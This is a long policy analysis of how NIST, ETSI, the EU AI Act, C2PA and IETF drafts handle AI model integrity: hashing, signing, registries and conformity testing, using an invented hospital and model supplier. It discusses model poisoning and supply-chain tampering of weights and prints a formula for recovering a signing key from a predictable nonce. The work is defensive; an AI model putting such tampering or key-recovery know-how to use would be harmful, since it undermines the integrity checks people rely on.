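Control SI-7 requires an organisation to "Employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to software, firmware and information, and to decide what to do when it finds one. The organisation lists what it will check. For the hospital's model, the list could name the 37 files and the system prompt, and the hospital could respond to a change by refusing to load the model and alerting the security officer. An enhancement, SI-7(1), adds checks at set times, such as every start-up.

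Control CM-14 requires the organisation to block the installation of components it has chosen unless each is "digitally signed using a certificate that is recognized and approved by the organization". This matches the advice to decide in advance whose signature to accept. SR-4 requires the organisation to "Document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" for the systems and components it lists, and SR-11 covers counterfeit components.

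An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a security failure would cause, and starts from a matching subset of the catalogue's controls, called a baseline. The moderate baseline includes SI-7 and the timed checks but not CM-14 or SR-4. A veterans' hospital with a moderate-impact system would therefore have to run integrity checks, but it could exclude the model's weights from them and accept an unsigned model.

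The two controls also differ in how clearly they cover model weights. SI-7 covers "information", which plainly includes a file of weights. CM-14 covers "software and firmware components", and a supplier could argue that this excludes weights because they are data. An agency can decide the question in its own security plan, but other agencies may decide it differently. NIST could clarify this with one sentence of guidance.

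### NIST's guidance on AI

SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, applies the secure development guide to generative AI and large general-purpose models. NIST advises developers to protect weights and configuration from unauthorised access and modification, to give users hashes or digital signatures for a model and its parts, and to track where those parts came from. It also advises organisations that acquire a model from someone else to check its integrity and provenance before using it. Of NIST's final documents, SP 800-218A comes closest to recommending signed models. However, it accepts a hash instead of a signature, and a hash from the model's own download page is much weaker evidence than a signature.

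NIST wrote SP 800-218A to carry out Executive Order 14110. The guide has outlasted the order as a voluntary document.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, or AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists AI 100-2 as final, released on 24 March 2025. The classification treats a poisoned model that reaches its victim through a supplier as a supply chain attack, with its own code, NISTAML.051. Other documents can use the codes to state exactly which attack a control addresses. The classification itself does not impose any controls.

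The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. One outcome is that staff assess the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using them. Another is that the organisation keeps an inventory of its software and systems. A model registry would help with both, but the framework does not specify which fields a registry should contain.

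### The control overlays

NIST's most direct work on applying the catalogue to AI began in the summer of 2025 with control overlays. An overlay adapts the general controls to one kind of system. It can add controls to a baseline, fill in blanks left in a control or explain how a control applies. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

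The concept paper came out on 14 August 2025. According to Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, NIST promised practical measures for organisations that deploy AI. The measures would be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. Federal agencies would still have their existing duties under SP 800-53, so an overlay would mostly affect how they carry them out.

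In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop. It set out five planned reports:

- IR 8605, an overview and method
- IR 8605A, on using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- IR 8605B, on adapting and using generative AI
- IR 8605C, on controls for AI developers
- IR 8605D, on AI agents

The generative AI report would cover the hospital's letter-writing model, and the one for developers would presumably cover Alder Labs' duties to protect and sign its weights. NIST began with predictive AI, using the examples of forecasting when machines will fail and screening job applicants.

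The outline has 11 worked examples of controls, some of which would help protect a model's integrity. For least privilege, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and serving program its own identity, with access only to the data and model files it needs. This reduces the number of accounts that could alter the weights. NIST also includes model configuration files in the baseline configuration, the agreed description of how a system is set up. In another example, it warns that small configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour and asks for an analysis of their effects.

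None of the worked examples explains how to check a model against an approved digest. SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 are only named in a longer list of candidates, along with an enhancement on automatic responses to integrity violations. CM-14, the control on signed components, is not on the list. Only one of the 11 examples, on threat modelling, cites the codes for supply chain attacks. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked for suggestions, so these omissions do not show that it has rejected the missing controls.

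The outline gives a format for each control, and SI-7 could fit it. The entry below is invented for the hospital's model and is not NIST's text.

| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-07, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stages | Model deployment; model maintenance |
| Assumption | The organisation already checks its ordinary software |
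| Blanks filled in | Check the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and system prompt. If any digest differs, refuse to load the model and alert the security officer |
| Discussion | Compare each file with the digest recorded at approval, before every load. Treat a converted or compressed copy as a new item with its own digest |
| Attack addressed | NISTAML.051, model poisoning through the supply chain |

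An entry like this would give the hospital most of what it needs from the catalogue. The tools for comparing digests already exist, so the entry doesn't depend on anything experimental.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026, more than three months after the June target, and lists no draft after the January outline.

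### From COSAiS to COSIS

The same update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST made the change to follow the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

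The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines super intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. The new name therefore covers a program that sorts job applications, not just superhuman machines. The order applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and does not require agencies to change earlier ones.

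The order also gives NIST no new task or power, and it expressly preserves the authority that agencies have by law. It asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. NIST's statutory duties on AI could shrink if Congress adopted a narrower definition and amended existing laws to match.

In practice, the change mainly makes documents harder to find. Someone looking for the overlays now has to search for both names, because the concept paper and outline still use the old one. Abbreviating super intelligence to "SI" is also confusing in this catalogue, where "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity, as in SI-7, the control for checking that files are unchanged.

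### No registry format and no duty to sign

None of these NIST documents specifies a model registry format or requires every model to be signed. The voluntary template in the READ AI Models Act would come closer to a registry format, but it does not include a digest.

| Document | Status | Who must follow it | What it offers on signed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 180-4, 202, 186-5, 204 and 205 | Final | Federal agencies, when they hash or sign sensitive information | Approved methods |
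| SP 800-53 | Final | Federal agencies, through FIPS 200 | CM-14, which is outside the baselines and worded for software |
| SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 | Nobody, unless a law, order or contract adopts it | A recommendation to provide hashes or signatures |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | Final, March 2025 | Nobody | A classification of attacks and defences |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Nobody | An outcome on checking authenticity, with no set method |
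| Control overlays | Outline, January 2026 | Nobody | SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 by name only |

A buyer can act before NIST fills the gaps. The veterans' hospital could add CM-14 to its security plan, list model weights among the components the control covers, and put the same requirement in its contract with Alder Labs. The private hospital could copy the wording. Each hospital would have to choose a signature format itself, and OMS would be a reasonable option.

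### The IAPS proposal

Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST go further by working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that evaluates AI models, on voluntary security standards for developers of the most advanced models. The standards would cover theft and tampering together, because separate frameworks could overlap or conflict. Government buyers could use them as a benchmark without making them compulsory for everyone.

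The standards would have three levels, based on the attackers a developer should be able to resist. These levels follow the security levels RAND devised for protecting model weights.

| Level | Typical attacker | Size of the operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations and disgruntled staff | About 10 professionals | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies in their standard operations | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
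| 3 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people for several years | Close to $1 billion |

NIST would write the first level before the others, since defences against the strongest attackers need more research.

For model development, the standards would cover records of training data, version control and fingerprints for models, and monitoring of insiders. They would also require more than one person to approve some actions. After deployment, developers would regularly check that the weights in use match a signed hash of the approved weights. Developers would also prove to users which model and system prompt they were using, and prove that the model had been trained to follow a particular model spec, the published document that describes how it should behave.

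Developers can already meet two of these demands, checking weights against a signed hash and using attestation to show which model is running. Proving how a company trained a frontier model is much harder because the published proofs cover only limited kinds of fine-tuning. NIST could reasonably require the first two long before it requires proof of training.

The levels fit theft better than poisoning. A thief has to defeat a company's defences, so a larger budget helps. Someone who plants text in public code repositories does not need a large team or a break-in, and Banerjee and Aarne's leading example is a lone researcher. Such a person would fall below level 1, but a developer at level 3 might still miss the poisoned text. An integrity standard should therefore base its data checks on how an attack works as well as how much the attacker can spend.

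The proposal also covers only frontier developers, so it would not directly help the hospital check a 4-bit copy made by a volunteer. Suppliers of smaller models could still adopt the same practices.

### The House bill on CAISI's duties

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a later administration could abolish it or change its purpose without a vote.

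A bill in the House would put it into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, keeping the same initials. In the text of 16 June 2026, the director's duties include evaluating and improving defences against seven kinds of threat. Three bear directly on model integrity:

- model tampering
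- serialization attacks, such as malicious pickle files
- supply chain attacks

The other four are data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction and jailbreaks. The centre would also help NIST's laboratories to develop and publish voluntary standards, and to assess whether developers of frontier systems adopt them. Assessing adoption could be useful, because nobody has a good count of how many developers sign their models.

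The bill does not mention digests, signatures or registries, and would give the director no power to make or enforce rules. If a developer gave the centre information about an activity, no government body could use it to regulate that activity. That protection might persuade companies to report problems they would otherwise hide. It also means that if a developer reported a tampered model, the centre might have to rely on the developer's cooperation to get it fixed.

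Representatives introduced the bill on 18 June, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to the American Institute of Physics' record *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee reports a vote of 29 to 0. It replaced the original text with a substitute and adopted further amendments, listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so details of the June text may have changed. The bill was still waiting for a full House vote in mid-September.

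A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also give CAISI a basis in law. Four senators from both parties introduced it on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would have NIST develop cybersecurity toolkits and the ability to stage mock attacks and defences. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but did not become law.

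### H.R. 8819

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed instead that NIST write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that agencies or their contractors use. His bill, H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would exempt national security systems. Where practicable, the standards would have to be specific enough for someone to test whether a system complies.

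Under H.R. 8819, NIST would send a standard to the Secretary of Commerce to issue under section 11331 once it judged the standard ready for wide use. FIPS become binding by the same legal route, so the bill could turn a recommendation to sign models into a duty for the veterans' hospital and its contractors.

H.R. 8819 offers a way to bind agencies, but its requirements would not necessarily cover tampering with models. The bill builds on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a broad voluntary guide from 2023, and leaves the content of the minimum requirements to NIST. It does not name model tampering, and it mentions provenance only for synthetic content, such as generated images. H.R. 9363 does name the threats, but it gives CAISI no power to bind anyone. A short amendment to either bill could combine the named threats with a way to bind agencies.

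H.R. 8819 has made less progress. It was not one of the ten AI bills the House Science Committee took up on 25 June. Like the others, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear what the new Democratic majorities will do on AI.

### Whether NIST should lead

The best argument for NIST is that organisations already use its work. Federal agencies have staff who know SP 800-53 and procedures for assessing its controls, so they could add models to the checks they already run. Outside groups have also built on SP 800-53. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 of its controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, which is meant to protect frontier development against attacks by states, draws on SP 800-53 and on a Defense Department standard for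 secret information.

NIST's lack of regulatory power may also help, because companies can discuss their weaknesses with it at less risk. Its role in AI standards has some bipartisan support. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has worked on several of the AI bills, argues against each new administration creating its own agency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to concentrate on standards.

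Resources are a difficulty, and NIST made the schedule for its overlays conditional on them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to link the practices in SP 800-218A to SP 800-53 controls, which would be especially useful to model developers, but marks it "resources pending". The June text of H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI and let it hire up to 15 technical experts at higher salaries. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year. Under either bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported amendments to raise the amount for CAISI and suggested that it should perhaps go higher still.

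NIST is also slow. If it keeps to its plan for 2027, the overlays will have taken at least 16 months to finish from the concept paper, and its missed deadlines for drafts make a longer delay likely. RAND published its 262 controls on 25 August 2026, before NIST had a draft of its first overlay. RAND's task was somewhat easier, because it could choose its own controls and focused on protecting weights for frontier developers. NIST has to consult widely and produce a text that covers several uses of AI and that many kinds of organisation can use.

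Some of NIST's slowness has been worth it. It spent eight years choosing quantum-resistant algorithms in a public contest, and in 2022 an outside researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalist signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. A quicker process might have made Rainbow a standard. But advice to compare a model's digest before loading it does not need the years of attack by mathematicians that a new signature algorithm does, so NIST could publish a short overlay entry on SI-7 without waiting for the full series.

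Doubts about NIST's independence have a longer history. In 2006 it published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to develop. Researchers showed the following year that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret value that would let them predict its output. In 2013, press reports based on leaked documents indicated that the NSA had planted such a weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that September and later withdrew it.

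The episode matters for signed models because an elliptic-curve signature needs a fresh secret number k. Anyone who can predict k can take a published signature (r, s) on a statement with digest z and calculate the publisher's private key:

d = (s·k − z) / r mod n

Forged signatures would pass verification along with the genuine ones. NIST later held public contests partly in response to the loss of trust, since anyone could submit a design or attack one.

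The administration renamed CAISI and shifted its focus towards innovation, and a presidential order changed the name of a technical project within three weeks. These changes show that NIST follows political direction on names and priorities, but neither altered a security control, so they don't show that its technical advice has suffered. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would also require the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standard and let the Secretary of Commerce study moving the centre out of NIST. Developers have knowledge that NIST needs, but they also have an interest in lenient rules. NIST should therefore publish their comments alongside each draft so that hospitals and other buyers can respond.

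## How other standards bodies treat model integrity

Hospitals outside the United States are more likely to cite European or international standards than NIST's documents. Alder Labs may therefore have to satisfy several documents from bodies with different members, procedures and legal force at the same time.

### Routes to a standard

Most technical formats begin as one group's software. The developers can keep a format within the group or take it to a more formal body, where more people have a say and approval takes longer. The times in the table are approximate.

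| Route | Who decides | Usual time | What the result offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source specification | The project's maintainers | Months | A public format that anyone can use |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | Months to about two years | The members' endorsement |
| Internet standard | A working group of the IETF, then its steering group | Two to four years, sometimes more | A permanent, numbered document |
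| International standard | National standards bodies | About three years | A text that buyers in many countries recognise |
| European harmonised standard | National standards bodies, then the European Commission | Three years or more | A legal presumption that whoever follows it complies with the law |

OMS took the first route, and its developers published the format less than three months after version 1.0 of their signing library.

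Participants in the IETF speak for themselves, and the chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus" rather than counting votes. ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that write computing standards together, ask national standards bodies to vote. A draft international standard goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

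A format can begin as an open project and later become an international standard. SPDX, a format for bills of materials, did so in 2021, when ISO and the IEC published version 2.2.1 as ISO/IEC 5962. Its AI profile was added three years later, in version 3.0, so a contract that cites the 2021 standard doesn't oblige the supplier to fill in the AI fields.

Of the five routes, only the European one is designed to have legal effect. It starts when the Commission asks for a standard to support a law. For most of the AI Act, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft and sends it out for enquiry. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national members then have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen other organisations, including trade union and consumer groups,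 may comment but not vote.

A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows. If the standard passes, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets the law.

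Only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is known to have gone from a Commission request to an announced reference so far. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission requested it in May 2023, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced the reference on 19 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. It gives none for Article 15, which deals with cybersecurity.

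CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to catch up. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure that skips the Formal Vote if the enquiry is positive and defers the comments to the next version. This saves months, but a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

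Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

The clearest requirement to publish hashes comes from ETSI, a third European standards body that began in telecommunications. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of its EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), states that "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so that recipients can verify the components' authenticity. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

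ETSI defines a developer as anyone, including an individual, who creates or adapts a model. The volunteer who made the 4-bit copy of Alder-70B-Instruct is therefore a developer, and would have to publish hashes of that copy to comply with the provision.

However, a hash from the model's own download page is weak evidence of authenticity, and the standard has no provision for signing the hash or publishing it elsewhere. It also doesn't specify a hash function or define "model components", so Alder Labs could arguably comply by posting an MD5 digest of each weight file, but not of the chat template, beside the download link.

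Other provisions support integrity less directly:

- Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets and have tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" them. This comes close to requiring a model registry, but the standard sets no fields for it.
- An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the documentation with users. The hospital would have to do this for a volunteer's copy with no stated history.
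- Developers and operators must run evaluations again on released models they intend to use, so the hospital couldn't rely only on Alder Labs' scores.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. This is a recommendation, and the standard doesn't define "major".

One provision requires an audit trail that covers how developers manage prompts over their life cycle, but another only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. A supplier without such a log could therefore disagree with an auditor about whether it is required.

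ETSI also warns that some developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, and refers readers to a separate guide. If a developer counted the hash provision among these, the rule would be weaker where users need it most, because open-weight models pass through many intermediaries.

EN 304 223 is a full European standard. ETSI published the first version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies approved the present version in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and they had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The deadline does not apply to companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. Following the standard therefore gives no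 presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Much of the ETSI standard comes from the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. The code contains the same requirement to release hashes, but its "shall" applies only to organisations that choose to follow it. After ETSI published the standard, Wired-Gov reported that the government would soon update the code to match.

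### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and the IEC are preparing their own guidance on threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090. In May 2026 it was still a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote in a 12-week ballot. Because the document recommends measures and sets no requirements, a supplier's statement that it "complies with 27090" would mean little, even after publication, unless the supplier listed the measures it had taken.

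The European committee has already borrowed definitions from the draft. An older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, does set requirements, but they concern how an organisation manages information security, so a company could meet them without publishing a digest for any of its models.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against attacks such as those that poison training data or pre-trained components. The article does not mention hashes or signatures.

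These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply:

- from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement
- from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

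Late standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Systems already on the market when their date arrives generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider might therefore hesitate to replace an old model with a better protected one.

Article 15 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, who is often not the publisher of the model inside it. A company that built a recruitment tool on Alder-70B-Instruct would have to meet Article 15, while Alder Labs would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. According to Legal 500, those duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The invented hospital's letter-drafting software might not be high-risk. Annex III does not list such letters, so the software's classification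 would depend largely on whether it counted as a medical device.

### The draft standard for Article 15

The standard meant to support this paragraph is the draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026 with a warning on its cover not to refer to it as a European Standard. German organisations had until 15 July to comment, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A catalogue entry from June gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

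Publication would still not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would first have to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 almost nine months after the enquiry ended. If the enquiry on prEN 18282 is positive and the Commission does not object, the same timetable would lead to citation in about April 2027, leaving providers seven months before the first deadline.

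The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It isn't obvious which category a file check belongs to. Comparing digests works the same way for a model as for a spreadsheet, which suggests it is conventional cybersecurity. But editing a model's weights fits CEN-CENELEC's definition of model poisoning, which includes manipulating "model parameters", and the draft has a clause on preventing, detecting and responding to model poisoning.

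The scope of the draft mentions neither hashes nor signatures, so a buyer should read clause 10.2, on model poisoning, before assuming that a compliant provider checks either. Even a measure named there might not be compulsory, because a provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for immature defences, but providers should not need it for comparing digests, which is well understood and takes little compute.

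The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may close part of the gap. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and require products with digital elements to protect data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. This covers a weight file whether it counts as data or software. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection.

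### C2PA credentials for models

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group best known for Content Credentials, signed records that show where a photograph or video came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these credentials to models. A model's credential holds a digest of each file and a signature, and it is normally stored in a separate file because model formats have no place for it. OMS works much the same way, but the two use different file structures, so software that checks one can't automatically check the other.

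C2PA's main addition is the "ingredient", a link from one item to those that went into it. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. A developer can also give each training checkpoint its own credential and list the previous checkpoint as an ingredient. The chain can continue to the model's output. If the hospital used C2PA, a discharge summary could carry a credential that listed Alder-70B-Instruct and the prompt as ingredients, and an investigator could trace the summary to a particular release.

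C2PA has no guidance yet on representing groups of models, such as a LoRA adapter and its base model. A publisher may describe the adapter as a fine-tuned model that depends on the base, or describe the two as models that work together. The first description is clear only to readers who know that an adapter cannot run alone, while the second is more explicit but repeats information. Two publishers could therefore describe the same pair differently, which would complicate an automatic search for descendants of a flawed base model.

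Developers should not copy the guidance's examples as they stand. One example labels a digest as SHA-1, an algorithm for which researchers have produced collisions. Several different files also have the same digest, which is evidently a placeholder.

The guidance also overstates the protection C2PA provides when it describes predictions as "secure" once C2PA protects the data, software and model, because signing does not detect poisoned data.

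### The IETF drafts

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, with signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Every record contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data.

This is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which has no standing as an IETF standard. The label "Standards Track" on its first page refers to what the author hopes it will become. In its notice, the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". This one was due to expire on 2 October 2026. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard for model attestation" because it follows this draft is mistaken or misleading.

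The signature on the model covers the weight tensors "in canonical order", but the draft doesn't define that order. The signature also leaves out the tokenizer and chat template, so the chain would not reveal a change to either.

For quantized copies, Sharif proposes recording the digest of the conversion program, which none of the files in Liu and Tsai's survey included. This would help anyone trying to rebuild a copy, though they would also need the calibration data. He also suggests rejecting copies whose weights differ too much from the original. However, Liu and Tsai's edit to a single token passed every statistical test they tried, so this limit would probably miss it too.

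Old answers might be difficult to check. The draft recommends that providers replace their answer-signing keys at least monthly and stop publishing each old key after a further 30 days, although they would keep it in an archive. If a patient complained in March about a letter from October, the hospital would need the archived key to check the letter, unless it had saved the key itself.

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has more standing, because the IETF formally chartered it and its documents need the group's consensus. SCITT's design applies to any product. Alder Labs would sign a statement about a model and send it to a transparency service. The service would check the statement against its rules, add it to an append-only log and return a receipt proving that the log contains the statement. Rekor does a similar job for Sigstore, but SCITT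 aims for a common design that different operators can run.

SCITT doesn't prescribe what a statement about a model must contain. The statement could contain an OMS manifest, a laboratory's test result or a notice that Alder Labs has withdrawn version 1.2. SCITT therefore complements the signing formats more than it competes with them.

### The texts compared

| Body and document | Status | Hashes | Signatures | Registry | Whom it binds |
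|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | European standard, December 2025 | Required | Not required | An internal inventory with no set fields | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| UK government, AI security code | Voluntary code, January 2025 | Required of those who follow it | Not required | An internal inventory | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft international standard in May 2026 | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Nobody |
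| EU, AI Act, Article 15 | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the EU database is separate | Providers of high-risk systems |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 | Not mentioned in its scope | Not mentioned in its scope | Not mentioned in its scope | Nobody |
| C2PA, guidance for AI | Published guidance | Part of each credential | Part of each credential | None | Nobody |
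| OpenSSF, OMS | Published format, June 2025 | Part of each signature file | Required | None | Nobody |
| Sharif, IETF draft | Individual draft, due to expire in October 2026 | Weights and training data | Proposed at every stage | None | Nobody |
| IETF, SCITT | Working-group design | Depends on the statement | Required on each statement | A public or private log | Nobody |

### Conflicts and gaps

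The documents differ on what counts as proof of origin. ETSI and NIST's SP 800-218A accept a hash alone, while OMS and C2PA require a signature. A supplier can satisfy all of them by signing a manifest of SHA-256 digests. The hospital could ask Alder Labs for this in one sentence of its contract that names the public key and requires the manifest to include the tokenizer and chat template.

Standards bodies also define key terms differently. CEN-CENELEC uses ISO's definition of integrity, "property of accuracy and completeness". A reader could easily conclude that a model with verified integrity gives accurate answers, which no digest can show. "Model poisoning" is more confusing, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses it for tampering with pre-trained components used in training, while C2PA uses it for changes made after training. The European draft repeats the Act's narrow wording in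 its scope but adopts a broader definition that covers both. If someone altered finished weights on a hub, lawyers could disagree about whether the Act's term applied.

The cybersecurity paragraph in Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses attacks by outsiders, so it offers little help when a provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model of its own. The Act's rules on substantial modification might apply, but a small change could fall below their threshold. ETSI's requirement that operators tell users before updating a model comes closer to covering this case, but users would still need attestation or a shared seed to check whether the operator had complied.

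ETSI's most practical omission is that it doesn't expressly require anyone to check a model against its published hash before loading it. It requires developers to publish hashes and operators to have tools to authenticate their assets, but both could do so without anyone ever running the check. ETSI also doesn't require anyone to publish a list of withdrawn hashes.

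## How a requirement could be tested and certified

To learn whether a requirement such as ETSI's rule on publishing hashes has any effect, somebody has to test for compliance, and a buyer needs a reason to trust the tester. Standards bodies call this work conformity assessment. In its full form it has five steps:

1. A standards body, regulator or buyer writes a requirement that a product can clearly pass or fail.
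2. Experts agree on a test method, so that two laboratories examining the same product get the same result.
3. An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory is competent to use the method. The usual standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025.
4. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate for a stated product, version and requirement.
5. Someone later checks that the products in use still match the one that passed. This is called surveillance, and it can end with the certification body withdrawing the certificate.

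Many products don't go through all of these steps. The supplier may test its own product and sign a declaration, as makers of many goods do in the EU, or the buyer may do the testing. Independent testing costs more and takes longer, so regulators tend to reserve it for products that could cause serious harm.

### Turning "ensure model integrity" into three requirements

A contract requirement to "ensure model integrity" is too vague to test consistently. One assessor might accept a locked server room, while another might expect a signature on every file. The hospital could replace the phrase with three requirements that an assessor can test.

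| Requirement | Test | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model enters service, a named person approves a manifest with the SHA-256 digest of every file that affects its answers, including the chat template and system prompt | Record which files the server opens and what text it sends to the model, then look for anything missing from the manifest | Signed approvals, the rule for computing the root digest, a list of running models |
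| The operator accepts a model only if a signer named in its written policy has signed it | Submit a model with no signature, then one with a valid signature from somebody else | The policy, the source of each key or identity, records of past checks |
| The server refuses to load a model unless its digests match a current approval | Change one byte of a weight file, edit the template, add an unlisted file, and try to load a version whose approval has expired | Server settings, logs of refused loads, the operator's own test results |

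The server must also load the unaltered model, or a broken server that refused everything would pass.

The assessor should then check everyday practice, because a server may comply only on the day of the test. If 59 loads picked at random from the past year's log all followed the rules, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of loads broke them (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048). That calculation assumes a complete log, so an assessor who doubts the operator also needs attestation or another record that the operator cannot rewrite.

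A certificate for these requirements would state only that the hospital runs the models it approved.

### How NIST validates cryptographic modules

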